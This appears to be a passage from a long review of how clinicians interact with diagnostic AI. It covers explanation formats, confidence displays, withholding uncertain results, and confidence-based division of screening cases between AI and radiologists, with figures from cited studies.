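Clinicians often don't know how reliable their AI is. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* reports an experiment on a step meant to calibrate physicians' trust in an AI's list of possible diagnoses. Physicians who went through the step were no more accurate than those who didn't, and they overestimated the AI's accuracy by about 30%. The step gave them no way to check whether they were trusting the AI too much.

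Mammography AI programs use different scales, such as 1 to 10 or percentages, and a software update can change what a given score means. To help radiologists interpret the scores, Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Is a score enough?* that a hospital run the AI on its own past cases and display two error rates next to each score. The false discovery rate is the share of patients scoring at least that high who were healthy, and the false omission rate is the share of patients scoring lower who had disease.

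In their example, a score of 0.2 has a false discovery rate of 98% and a false omission rate of 0.24%, which means that two in 100 women who score 0.2 or more have cancer, compared with about one in 400 of those who score less. A radiologist who had read 0.2 as a 20% chance of cancer could see from these rates that the risk is much lower.

But the rates are averages for everyone on each side of the threshold, not the risk for a woman whose score is exactly 0.2. Her risk is probably below 2%, because the group above the threshold includes women with much higher scores. The cancer rate among women with similar scores would be easier to use. Bernstein and colleagues expect their version mainly to reduce false alarms, and they describe a reader study that could test it.

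### Explanations that persuade

A language model can give a written argument along with its diagnosis. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a study published in *Radiology* in August 2026, in which researchers at Seoul National University Hospital had ten readers diagnose 100 chest cases. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, the readers first worked without help and then with either GPT-5 or GPT-4o, assigned at random. GPT-5, which worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right on 76% of cases, while GPT-4o, which worked from the images themselves, was right on 27%.

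Better-argued explanations made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (1.71). If a reader would otherwise accept a wrong suggestion 40% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.71 raises that to 53%. Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54), which would lower the same 40% to about 26%.

AuntMinnie reproduces one case of each kind. In the first, the model misdiagnosed a chest-wall tumour as a synovial sarcoma, with an explanation that scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted it. In the second, three of five readers had chosen the wrong diagnosis for a lung infection, but all five chose the right one after reading the model's excellent explanation. Readers could not have told from the quality of the explanations which diagnosis was correct.

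The model's own confidence had the strongest association with what the researchers call adequate interaction (odds ratio 3.82), but this doesn't show that displaying confidence helps readers catch errors. The researchers did not assign confidence at random, and confident suggestions are more likely to be right, so a reader who accepts every suggestion will do better on the confident ones.

The format of an explanation may also matter. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment comparing several formats for a language model's advice. Step-by-step reasoning improved physicians' accuracy by 12.2% over no model and by 7.2% over a diagnosis without explanation. A list of possible diagnoses, which doctors are used to seeing, made them more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. Perhaps physicians could check each step of the reasoning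 against the image, while a list only gave them more plausible options.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that explanations help when their quality matches the quality of the advice. A bad explanation for a correct answer lowers performance. A correct explanation for a wrong answer also lowers it, because the explanation persuades people to accept the answer. A similar mismatch may be why heat maps protected radiologists in the Milan mammography experiment.

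### Boxes, heat maps and comparison images

RSNA's *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024) describes a study in which Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and colleagues tested two kinds of AI explanation on 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists. Each physician opened eight chest X-rays and then saw advice from a simulated AI, which was right on six and wrong on two. Half of the design varied the type of explanation. Some physicians saw boxes on the X-ray marking where to look (local explanations), and others saw a typical example of the suggested diagnosis for comparison (global explanations).

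| Explanation | Physicians' accuracy, AI right | Physicians' accuracy, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Box on the X-ray | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Comparison image | 85.3% | 26.1% |

Accuracy was 7.5 points higher with the boxes when the AI was right and 2.5 points lower when it was wrong, though only the first difference was statistically significant. On these figures, boxes give higher overall accuracy unless the AI is wrong more than 75% of the time. But both groups had very low accuracy when the AI was wrong, and nobody read the cases without AI, so it is unclear how much of that the AI caused.

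Physicians shown boxes also agreed with the AI faster, whether or not it was right. They spent about 19 seconds on correct advice and 20 on wrong advice. On a normal X-ray that the AI labelled as pneumonia, 6 of 28 physicians shown a box got the diagnosis right, compared with 11 of 28 shown a comparison image. This is a single case, but a box around harmless tissue could plausibly make a false alarm more convincing.

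The AI also displayed a confidence between 65% and 94%. The researchers chose this number at random, so it was no lower when the AI was wrong, and an ideal physician would have ignored it. When the advice was right, boxes helped more than comparison images only at high confidence for non-radiologists and only at low confidence for radiologists. But the researchers also drew tighter boxes and chose clearer comparison images at high confidence, so the number itself may not have caused these differences.

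Showing confidence as colour may help readers more than showing it as a number. In *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System* (Hong, Hwang and colleagues, 2023), five trainee radiologists read 249 chest X-rays with commercial software that showed its findings as outlines with a confidence number, as heat maps coloured by confidence, or as both. Sensitivity was 68.2% with outlines, 70.3% with heat maps and 71.5% with both, while specificity stayed at about 89%. Specificity should have fallen if the trainees had simply accepted more of the software's marks, because the software's own specificity was only 70.1%.

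The combined display seems to have reduced misses a little without increasing false alarms. The benefit probably came on findings the software had marked, and Hong and colleagues did not report separately on the roughly 25 abnormal X-rays it missed. They also warn that the software's confidence score does not match the true probability of an abnormality, and that readers may neglect a real finding because it appears in a low-confidence colour.

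*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* found the opposite pattern when radiologists checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Those whose AI explained its output had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those given an unexplained result. Both groups detected 90.4% of the diseased cases, so explanations did not reduce misses, and the whole gain must have come from helping radiologists dismiss false alarms. Specificity, calculated from these figures, was about 77% with explanations and 68% without.

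Clinicians' preferences are a poor basis for choosing a display. Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023) found in *Impact of different artificial intelligence user interfaces* that the display format affected how well radiologists detected lung nodules, but their preferences did not match their performance.

### Output kept in the patient's file

Michael Bernstein's group, which ran the mock-jury experiments, published a test of both boxes and record-keeping in 2023. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided each time whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan. Half of the X-rays showed lung cancer. The AI was a sham whose label, "Normal" or "Abnormal", appeared in the corner of the image and was read aloud by the experimenter. The label was wrong on 12 X-rays, with four cancers labelled normal and eight healthy cases labelled abnormal.

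The first session had no AI. In two others the radiologists saw only the AI's label. The researchers told them in one of these sessions that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, and in the other that the results would be deleted. In the last session the results stayed in the file and abnormal labels came with a box. The analysis covers five radiologists, because the sixth realized the cover story was false.

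| Session | Cancers missed when the AI's label was "Normal" (4 cases) | False alarms when the AI's label was "Abnormal" (8 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Kept in file, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Kept in file, box on abnormal results | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong output did a great deal of harm in every version, but the differences between versions are much less certain. Five radiologists reading four cancers gives only 20 readings per session, so the fall from 33.0% to 20.7% with boxes amounts to two or three readings. That fall was just statistically significant (P = 0.04), while the fall to 26.7% with deletion was not (P = 0.13). For false alarms, the effect was significant for deletion (P = 0.03) but not for boxes (P = 0.19), even though both had the same rate.

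It is odd that boxes should reduce misses, because the four missed cancers never had a box and looked the same on screen with and without the box design. The researchers suggest that boxes save effort on abnormal images, leaving radiologists more energy to search the others. But the box session always came last, when the radiologists were seeing every X-ray for the fourth time, so they may have become better at reading those images. The boxes did help radiologists find more of the cancers that the AI had correctly labelled abnormal.

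A simpler explanation for the effect of deletion is that radiologists fear being sued, and deleting the label removes the evidence that they overrode it. No patient could sue over the experiment, so the pressure could be considerably stronger in a real hospital.

However, a hospital that deletes the output cannot find out how often its AI was wrong or how often clinicians followed it, and so cannot estimate b or h. It could store the results in a separate quality database instead of the patient's file, but radiologists who expected a court to obtain that database would have the same reason as before to agree with the AI.

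## Withholding uncertain results and choosing which findings to show

Withholding an AI result keeps it from influencing the clinician's decision, whereas deleting it from the patient's file doesn't change what the radiologist saw while deciding. Computer scientists call withholding uncertain results selective prediction. If a system could hide all its wrong results and no others, clinicians would benefit from the correct ones without being misled or having to judge which to trust. No system can identify its wrong results with certainty, so designers need a rule for estimating which results are wrong.

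### Rules for hiding results

The simplest rule hides any result below a set level of confidence. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) applies a version of this rule to wildlife photographs. The AI scores each photo from 0 to 1 for the presence of an animal, and the system passes photos that score between two cut-offs to a person. The method for choosing the cut-offs tests every pair on a grid, using photos for which the AI's scores, people's answers and the truth are known. It keeps the pair with the highest combined accuracy that doesn't pass on more than a permitted share of photos.

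A display can also show only one kind of result. Ordinary CAD marks show only suspicious findings, while the software in the German PRAIM screening study at first labelled only examinations it scored as clearly normal. This design uses a single threshold and displays only the results on one side of it. It hides less than it seems to, because readers who know that the software marks everything above the threshold can infer that an unmarked mammogram scored below it.

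Under the most ambitious rule, the interface shows an AI result to a reader only when a second model predicts that seeing it will improve that reader's decision. The second model can base this prediction on the case, the AI's result, and the reader's provisional answer or past record.

### A middling score is not an uncertain one

Confidence rules often treat a score near the middle of the scale as a sign that the AI is unsure. But a malignancy score estimates how likely cancer is, and certainty describes how far that estimate can be relied on. One way to measure certainty is to train several versions of a model and see how much they disagree. Suppose five versions estimate the cancer risk of three women:

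| | Estimates from the five versions | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Woman A | 48%, 49%, 50%, 51%, 52% | 50% |
| Woman B | 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% | 50% |
| Woman C | 0%, 0%, 1%, 1%, 13% | 3% |

The five versions agree about woman A. If their scores are calibrated, half of the women like her have cancer, which is more than 50 times the rate in English screening, and a radiologist would want to know that. Woman B has the same average score, but it means very little because the versions disagree about her. A rule that hides mid-range scores would hide both women's results and show woman C's as normal, although one version gave her a risk well above the others. A rule based on disagreement would show woman A's result and hide woman B's.

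Disagreement among the five versions is also an imperfect guide, since all five may have learned from the same images and may overlook the same kind of tumour.

### Learning when advice will help

The fullest test of a system that learns when to advise comes from criminal justice, not medicine. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, had 1,096 online participants estimate how likely defendants were to break the terms of their release before trial. The system worked as follows:

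1. The participant estimated the risk unaided.
2. A risk algorithm made its own estimate, which stayed hidden.
3. A second model predicted whether the algorithm's estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's.
4. If so, the system showed the algorithm's estimate and the participant could revise. Otherwise the first answer stood.

To train the second model, Noti and Chen used 6,250 estimates that 250 people had previously made about defendants whose outcomes were known. They labelled each estimate "advise" if the algorithm had been more accurate than the person and "do not advise" if it hadn't. In the new experiment, the model made the right choice 74% of the time.

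The score in this table is one minus the squared error, so higher is better. To calculate the error rates, Noti and Chen counted any estimate above 30% as "high risk".

| When participants saw the advice | Average score | Violators rated low risk | Non-violators rated high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | 36% | 53% |
| Always, after their own estimate | 0.770 | 42% | 38% |
| When the second model recommended it | 0.781 | 51% | 23% |
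| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.825 | 38% | 20% |

The learned rule beat constant advice on the average score, but with it participants missed more of the people who went on to break their terms. In a clinic, this would mean fewer false alarms but more missed disease, and a hospital that considers a missed cancer as bad as several false alarms might well prefer constant advice. The last row suggests the trade-off is not inevitable, though no real system would know the outcome in advance.

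Participants also paid more attention to advice when they saw it less often. When the algorithm's estimate differed from their own, they adopted its exact estimate 31% of the time if they always saw it, and 74% of the time under the learned rule. Better-chosen advice does not explain most of this increase, because the figure was 68% when the system picked the cases at random. If clinicians react in the same way, each wrong result that the rule fails to hide will do more harm. For example, if a rule hid half of the wrong results but readers followed the other half twice as often, they would follow as many wrong results as before.

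Noti and Chen's training labels record whether the algorithm was more accurate than the person, but a person may ignore good advice, so the labels don't quite capture whether seeing the algorithm's estimate would have helped. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2022), in *Learning to Advise Humans in High-Stakes Settings*, therefore account for the probability that the person will accept advice that contradicts them, which depends largely on how confident the person is. Their system advises only if one of its rules covers the case and the probability of acceptance is at least 50%. Its training also penalizes every contradiction, because resolving one takes time and effort. They tested it only on simulated people. I would be wary of the acceptance condition in medicine, because the system would not warn a radiologist who is confidently wrong about a mammogram and therefore unlikely to accept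 the warning.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) takes a more direct approach. It estimates how many errors people make with and without a recommendation, then chooses the display rule that minimises errors. In effect, this measures b and h separately for different kinds of case. The method needs decisions made with and without AI, which a hospital could get by hiding the output on a random sample of cases. According to the paper, people often prefer simple rules for their transparency, even though these may cause more errors than flexible ones.

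Other systems choose among several forms of help. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one that can give a recommendation, an explanation without a recommendation, help on request, or no help. It can be designed to improve the person's own skill as well as the immediate decision. Bhatt and Chen (2023) describe a tool in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* that learns which form of support suits each person, starting with no information about them. Such a tool needs feedback on whether its choices led to correct decisions, but in breast screening a missed cancer may not be discovered for two years.

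### What readers infer from a blank screen

If a system withholds an uncertain result and shows nothing in its place, the screen looks the same as it does for a confident "normal". Dutch figures give a sense of what this could mean in screening. According to Gommers, the programme screened 874,391 women in 2024 and found 6,303 cancers, and about 2,200 more come to light each year within two years of a negative result. That makes roughly 10 cancers per 1,000 women. Suppose an AI sorts 1,000 women into three groups (the sizes are invented):

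| AI result | Women | Cancers | Risk of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as suspicious | 26 | 6 | 23% |
| Withheld as uncertain | 280 | 3 | 1.1% |
| Normal | 694 | 1 | 0.14% |

Without a notice, radiologists see 974 unmarked mammograms. If they assume the software confidently rated all of them normal, they underestimate the risk for the 280 women in the middle group by a factor of more than seven. Three of the four unmarked cancers are in that group. The software gave no incorrect result for these three women, but the effect on the radiologists' search is the same as if it had labeled their mammograms normal.

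An explicit notice would separate the two groups, but it would appear on more than a quarter of mammograms, for women whose risk is about average, so radiologists would probably soon stop reading it. If a system abstained less often, and on harder cases, its notice might be more useful because readers could treat it as a warning to look carefully.

Readers seem to rely on the absence of a mark. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed the AI in 70% of the cases where it missed an abnormality and 76% of those where it raised a false alarm. Some of them would have made the same mistakes alone, so these figures overstate the AI's influence. Readers can also overrule the AI when it marks nothing. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, most of the seven radiologists correctly disagreed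 with the AI in 76 instances, 52 of which were fractures or other findings it had missed. But these counts don't show how often radiologists went along with a miss.

Withholding a wrong "normal" helps only if the clinician would have found the disease unaided. In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026) compared an AI's errors on retinal photographs with readings by specialists who had not seen its output. For age-related macular degeneration, both specialists in a pair correctly ruled out the disease in 64% to 94% of the photographs where the AI had raised a false alarm, but both found it in only 3% to 30% of those where the AI had missed it. For diabetic eye disease, the ranges were 90% to 97% and 46% to 54%. These figures count only photographs that both specialists read correctly, so they are lower than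 they would be for one reader. They still suggest that hiding wrong output will protect clinicians from false alarms more reliably than from misses.

### Telling people that the AI has deferred

Bondi and colleagues, again using wildlife photographs, tested whether showing people a notice works better than showing them nothing. They asked 198 online participants whether each of 80 photos that their AI system had passed to people contained an animal. The photos came with one of four messages, and the AI was right on exactly half of the photos.

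| Message | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's guess | about 56.5% |
| The AI deferred, with its guess | about 59% |

(The last two figures are calculated from published averages.) The notice alone worked best. The system had deferred on all 80 photos, so the notice gave no information about which were harder and must have changed how people looked at them. Bondi and colleagues suspect that participants took it as a sign that a photo was difficult and concentrated harder. But each participant saw all four messages and may have made less effort on photos without a notice, which would exaggerate the benefit.

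Compared with no message, seeing the AI's guess raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 when the AI was wrong. Showing the guess therefore lowers overall accuracy if the AI is wrong on more than about 37% of photos. The AI was wrong on 42% of the photos that the system would hand over in normal use, so hiding its guesses was the right choice, although showing them would have lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

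Wrong guesses had more influence partly because they contradicted people more often. People working without any message already agreed with the AI on 70% of the photos it got right but only 45% of those it got wrong, so correct guesses had fewer answers to change.

### Withholding wrong results from clinicians

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested withholding on 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients. It appears to be the only clinical experiment from 2025 or 2026 that isolates the effect of withholding when the AI is wrong, and its results are much less encouraging than those of the wildlife study.

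The patients in the test cases had acute respiratory failure, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) or any combination of them. An AI scored each condition from 0 to 100, and the clinician decided whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw every score. For the other group, the system replaced 28 of its 135 predictions with the message "the model defers to you". Nearly all 28 were wrong, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. The experiment therefore tests how clinicians respond to almost ideal withholding.

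These are the results for the 28 predictions:

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's score | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A notice that the AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding uncertain results eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but did not reduce the extra missed treatments. For patients who needed treatment, a notice that the AI had deferred did as much harm as a score that wrongly indicated the condition was unlikely. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more dangerous error in acute respiratory failure.

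Before they could continue, clinicians in the withholding group had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. They may still have read it as a "no", although they should then also have given fewer unneeded treatments than they did without AI, and they didn't. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the visible scores drew attention away from the hidden one. A clinician who sees a high score for heart failure and a deferral for pneumonia may treat the heart failure and fail to consider pneumonia. This could not happen in the wildlife study, where each photo had only one question. Mammography software that hides one uncertain region and marks another would carry the same risk.

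Missed treatments rose by about the same amount in both groups, and tiredness may account for some of the rise because the cases without AI always came first. Among the 78 clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, the rate of missed treatments was 35% without AI and 37% after a deferral, while among the others it rose from 30% to 43%. Training might therefore help, but the clinicians who had used these tools were also older and more often physicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference in missed treatments was statistically significant. They also did not include a group that saw a blank instead of a notice, and no clinical experiment seems to have compared the two.

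Most other evaluations of withholding are simulations, which assume that clinicians who don't see a result decide as they would without AI. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) ran one such simulation with emergency-department records in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*. They trained "auditor" models to predict when the main AI would be wrong or uncertain, and hid its output from simulated clinicians in those cases.

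Withholding some AI results kept a weaker AI from making the simulated clinicians' decisions worse, but it also reduced how much they gained from a better AI. For discharge decisions at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, the clinicians' recorded decisions had an AUC of 0.905 and the AI had 0.814. The simulated clinicians' AUC fell to 0.814 when they saw every result and rose to 0.914 with the best auditor. For triage, where the AI was better than the clinicians (0.868 compared with 0.772), showing every result gave 0.796 and the auditors gave at most 0.784.

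Real clinicians would probably benefit less than the simulated ones. If real clinicians miss more after a deferral, as they did in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the simulation leaves out the main harm of withholding. The simulated clinicians also changed their minds only when the AI predicted a worse outcome than they did, so a falsely reassuring result could never mislead them. Brown and colleagues warn that users who learn that the system hides doubtful results may trust the visible ones more, which would be dangerous if the patient population changed and the auditor no longer caught the errors.

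### Where to set the threshold for marks

An operating threshold also withholds results, because the screen shows nothing for scores below it. In the hypothetical example of 1,000 women, the developer could mark only the 26 most suspicious mammograms or also mark some or all of the uncertain group.

| Threshold | Cancers marked | Cancers left unmarked | False marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 4 | 20 |
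| Middle | 8 | 2 | 99 |
| Low | 9 | 1 | 297 |

Moving from high to middle marks two more cancers at a cost of 79 false marks, and moving on to low marks one more at a cost of 198. What matters is how readers respond. Suppose an unmarked cancer is 30 percentage points more likely to be missed than it would be without AI, and 5% of false marks lead to a recall that would not otherwise have happened. At the high threshold, the AI's errors then cause 1.2 extra missed cancers and one extra recall. At the middle threshold they cause 0.6 and five, and at the low threshold 0.3 and 15. The first step down costs about seven recalls for each missed cancer it prevents, and the second about 33. (A lower threshold also gives readers help with more of the cancers.)

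These response rates would change, since readers dismiss marks more readily when many are false. Readers have good reason to trust a blank screen, because even at the high threshold only four of the 974 unmarked women have cancer.

Baek and colleagues measured the trade-off on real photographs in a simulated workflow. The AI and one specialist read each image, and a second specialist settled disagreements. For macular degeneration, they raised the AI's target sensitivity from 95% to 99.5%. With one pair of specialists, the workflow's sensitivity rose from 85.4% to 94.0% and its specificity fell from 99.2% to 96.7%. For retinal vein occlusion, where the specialists almost always agreed, sensitivity rose by less than one percentage point.

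The developers had set the main threshold to give 99% sensitivity on other photographs, but on these the AI alone found only 93% of the cases of macular degeneration and diabetic eye disease. A hospital that relies on the advertised sensitivity could therefore have several times as many silent misses as it expects, and would need to check the threshold on its own patients.

A badly chosen threshold can outweigh an improvement in how well readers correct errors. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were better at correcting a wrong first read from the AI than one from a person, but the AI's threshold produced so many false alarms that final accuracy was lower after an AI first read than after a human one (80.8% compared with 85.0%). The researchers who tracked British readers' eye movements recommend choosing thresholds carefully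 to limit automation bias, AuntMinnie reports. A lower threshold would have left fewer cancers unmarked in their experiment, but readers would not have searched any harder for the rest.

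## Dividing cases between AI and human readers by the AI's confidence

Case division goes further than withholding doubtful results from clinicians, because the AI decides the cases in which it is confident without any human reading. Clinicians read the rest, ideally without seeing the AI's output. Hiding the output prevents clinicians from anchoring on it, but when the AI is confident and wrong, no reader is there to catch the error.

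Few researchers propose letting AI decide every case. Frazer, Peña-Solorzano and colleagues (2024) note in *Comparison of AI-integrated pathways with human-AI interaction in population mammographic screening* that AI compares well with individual radiologists but cannot match the multi-reader systems of Australia, Sweden and the UK. Dividing cases is meant to limit the AI to those where it does better than people.

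### The two-threshold rule

In breast screening, the usual rule sets two thresholds on the AI's cancer score:

1. Below the lower threshold, the woman gets a normal result.
2. Above the upper threshold, the programme recalls her.
3. Between the two, radiologists read her mammogram in the ordinary way.

Suppose the AI sorts 1,000 women into the same three groups as in the earlier example of blank screens. The table uses invented numbers to compare double reading of every mammogram with dividing the cases between the AI and human readers.

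| AI score | Women | Cancers | Double reading of everyone: cancers found / false alarms | Case division: cancers found / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the upper threshold | 26 | 6 | 5 / 8 | 6 / 20 |
| Between the thresholds | 280 | 3 | 2 / 5 | 2 / 5 |
| Below the lower threshold | 694 | 1 | 1 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 10 | 8 / 15 | 8 / 25 |

Dividing cases cuts the number of readings from 2,000 to 560. Both arrangements find eight cancers, but dividing cases finds one that the radiologists would have missed and misses one they would have found, so that woman gets a letter saying she is healthy. The ten extra false alarms come from recalling women based only on the AI's output, so designers usually set the upper threshold very high.

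When cases are divided by the AI's confidence, the harm term h in the net-gain formula is zero for AI errors in the cases passed to people, provided they don't see the AI's result. For the AI's confident errors, h is at its maximum, the share of those cases that readers would have got right alone.

The eye-tracking experiment by Taib and colleagues gives a rough idea of whether this exchange is worthwhile. Readers found 71% of the AI-missed cancers when working alone and 39% with the AI's marks on screen. If cases were divided, readers would find 71% of the missed cancers that reached them and none of those the AI had confidently dismissed. They would find more of these cancers overall than with the marks on screen if the AI dismissed fewer than about 45% of them. This limit assumes that the dismissed cancers are no harder to see than the others. If they are harder, readers would have missed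 many of them anyway, so dismissing them does less harm.

### A large German simulation

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, tested the two-threshold rule on past mammograms from the German screening programme. Vara, which developed the AI, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

They chose the thresholds on one set of mammograms and tested them on others, including 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two screening sites that had supplied no training data. In their main version, 97% of the cancers in the first set scored above the lower threshold, and 98% of the healthy women scored below the upper one. For mammograms between the thresholds, they used the radiologist's original decision.

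| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Mammograms the AI correctly clears |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
| Division, thresholds at 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Division, thresholds at 97% and 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Division, thresholds at 99% and 97% | 91.8% | 92.6% | 44.5% |

The AI alone was worse than a radiologist on both measures, but the main version of case division beat the radiologist on both. This is possible because the AI did not decide the mammograms it was least confident about. At the Dutch detection rate of 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women, the improvement amounts to about ten fewer false alarms per 1,000 women and one more cancer detected per about 5,300 women.

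These figures describe one reader in a pair, before any consensus discussion. The other radiologist still reads every mammogram and could catch a cancer that the AI had classified as normal. Leibig and colleagues suggest that both readers could use the system, which would more than halve the total reading. But then neither radiologist would read the mammograms that the AI classified as normal. If both readers in the Netherlands had used the system and the 97% figure held there, about 190 of the 6,303 cancers found in 2024 would have been in mammograms that no radiologist read.

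The AI might make up some of that loss by flagging cancers that both radiologists had missed. The simulation cannot show how many, because Leibig and colleagues included only cancers that screening had found.

The workflow that Leibig and colleagues propose also differs slightly from the one they simulated. A radiologist would get a prefilled normal report for each mammogram the AI confidently classified as normal, and a warning after dismissing one that the AI rated highly suspicious. The simulation assumes that radiologists accept every report and every warning. Leibig and colleagues argue that human oversight of the AI's mistakes could only improve the results, although they acknowledge that radiologists might also reject correct output. But a prefilled normal report is a strong anchor, so a hospital that used one would pay for human reading and might get little independent judgement.

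### Learning where people do better

Handing a low-confidence case to a clinician is worthwhile only if the clinician is likely to do better than the AI. CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), a method from Google and DeepMind, uses past cases to estimate when this is true. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022), published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, describes the method. CoDoC needs the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each past case. It doesn't need access to the AI's internal workings, so a hospital could use it with a commercial product.

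Consider a mammogram that the AI would call normal. Handing it over changes the outcome only if the clinician would call it abnormal, which means a detected cancer if the woman has one and a false alarm if she doesn't. In simplified form, CoDoC hands over cases with a given score if:

λ × (share of all cancers that have this score and that clinicians detect) > (1 − λ) × (share of all healthy cases that have this score and that clinicians wrongly flag)

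The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much sensitivity matters compared with specificity. Suppose the left-hand share is 0.4% and the right-hand share is 1%. With λ at 0.5, the AI keeps these cases, because 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 is less than 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. With λ at 0.8, the cases go to clinicians, because 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 is more than 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. When the AI would call a mammogram abnormal, CoDoC compares the false alarms that clinicians would clear with the cancers they would miss.

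There may be only a few cancers near any one score, so CoDoC smooths these shares across neighbouring scores. Leibig's approach, which searches directly for the best thresholds, gave nearly identical results with many past cases but did worse with fewer than about 1,000.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months.

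| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |

The workflow in the fifth row is the most impressive, since it does slightly better than double reading in both columns while reducing human readings from 2.1 per woman to 0.7. The workflow in the last row finds about one more cancer per 2,000 women than double reading, but produces roughly 18 more false alarms for each additional cancer.

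Dvijotham and colleagues also describe the single-reader version as more accurate than double reading, at 15% of one reader's workload. But its sensitivity is 3.2 percentage points lower, which means about one more missed cancer per 2,000 women. They treat this as no worse because their statistical test allows a difference of up to five points, though a screening programme would probably want a stricter test.

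On mammograms from a New York hospital, CoDoC had a specificity of 90.9%, compared with 84.5% for a single radiologist, and the same sensitivity of 96.7%. The published counts imply that this test included only about 30 cancers, so that sensitivity is 29 out of 30.

Dvijotham and colleagues also tested CoDoC with five commercial programs that check chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis, using images from 23,954 people in Bangladesh. CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of the programs but did not improve the two most accurate ones. Its failure to improve those two may be the most useful result. To find out whether any rule based on the programs' scores could have helped, the researchers gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases, and the gain was still close to zero. Both programs beat the radiologists at nearly every score, so there was no group of cases worth handing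 to a radiologist.

Dividing cases between AI and human readers stops being useful if the AI outperforms the human readers even when it is unsure. A hospital can check this on its own past cases before changing anyone's work.

### Verboom's certainty-based division

In *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident*, Verboom, Kroes and colleagues (2025) tested dividing cases using separate measures of cancer risk and certainty. According to Healthcare in Europe, when the AI was certain, an examination counted as normal if the estimated probability of cancer was below a threshold, and the woman was due for recall if it was above. Two radiologists read the examinations on which the AI was uncertain.

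According to AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, the simulation used 41,469 Dutch screening examinations from 2003 to 2018, with 332 screen-detected cancers and 34 interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening. *AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that radiologists still had to read 61.9% of the examinations, while recall and cancer detection rates stayed close to those of ordinary double reading.

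One of the certainty measures was the entropy of the AI's average probability of cancer for the most suspicious region. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, entropy is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy reaches a maximum of 1 at a probability of 50%, and falls to 0.47 at 10% or 90% and to 0.08 at 1% or 99%. Letting the AI decide only when the entropy is below 0.47 is therefore the same as setting two probability thresholds, with the AI deciding cases below 10% or above 90%.

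Entropy is also the same for women A and B in the earlier example of five model versions, because both have an average of 50%. That matters less here than when a system withholds results, since both women would go to two radiologists. But because the output is hidden from them, the radiologists would not learn that the five versions agree on a 50% risk for woman A.

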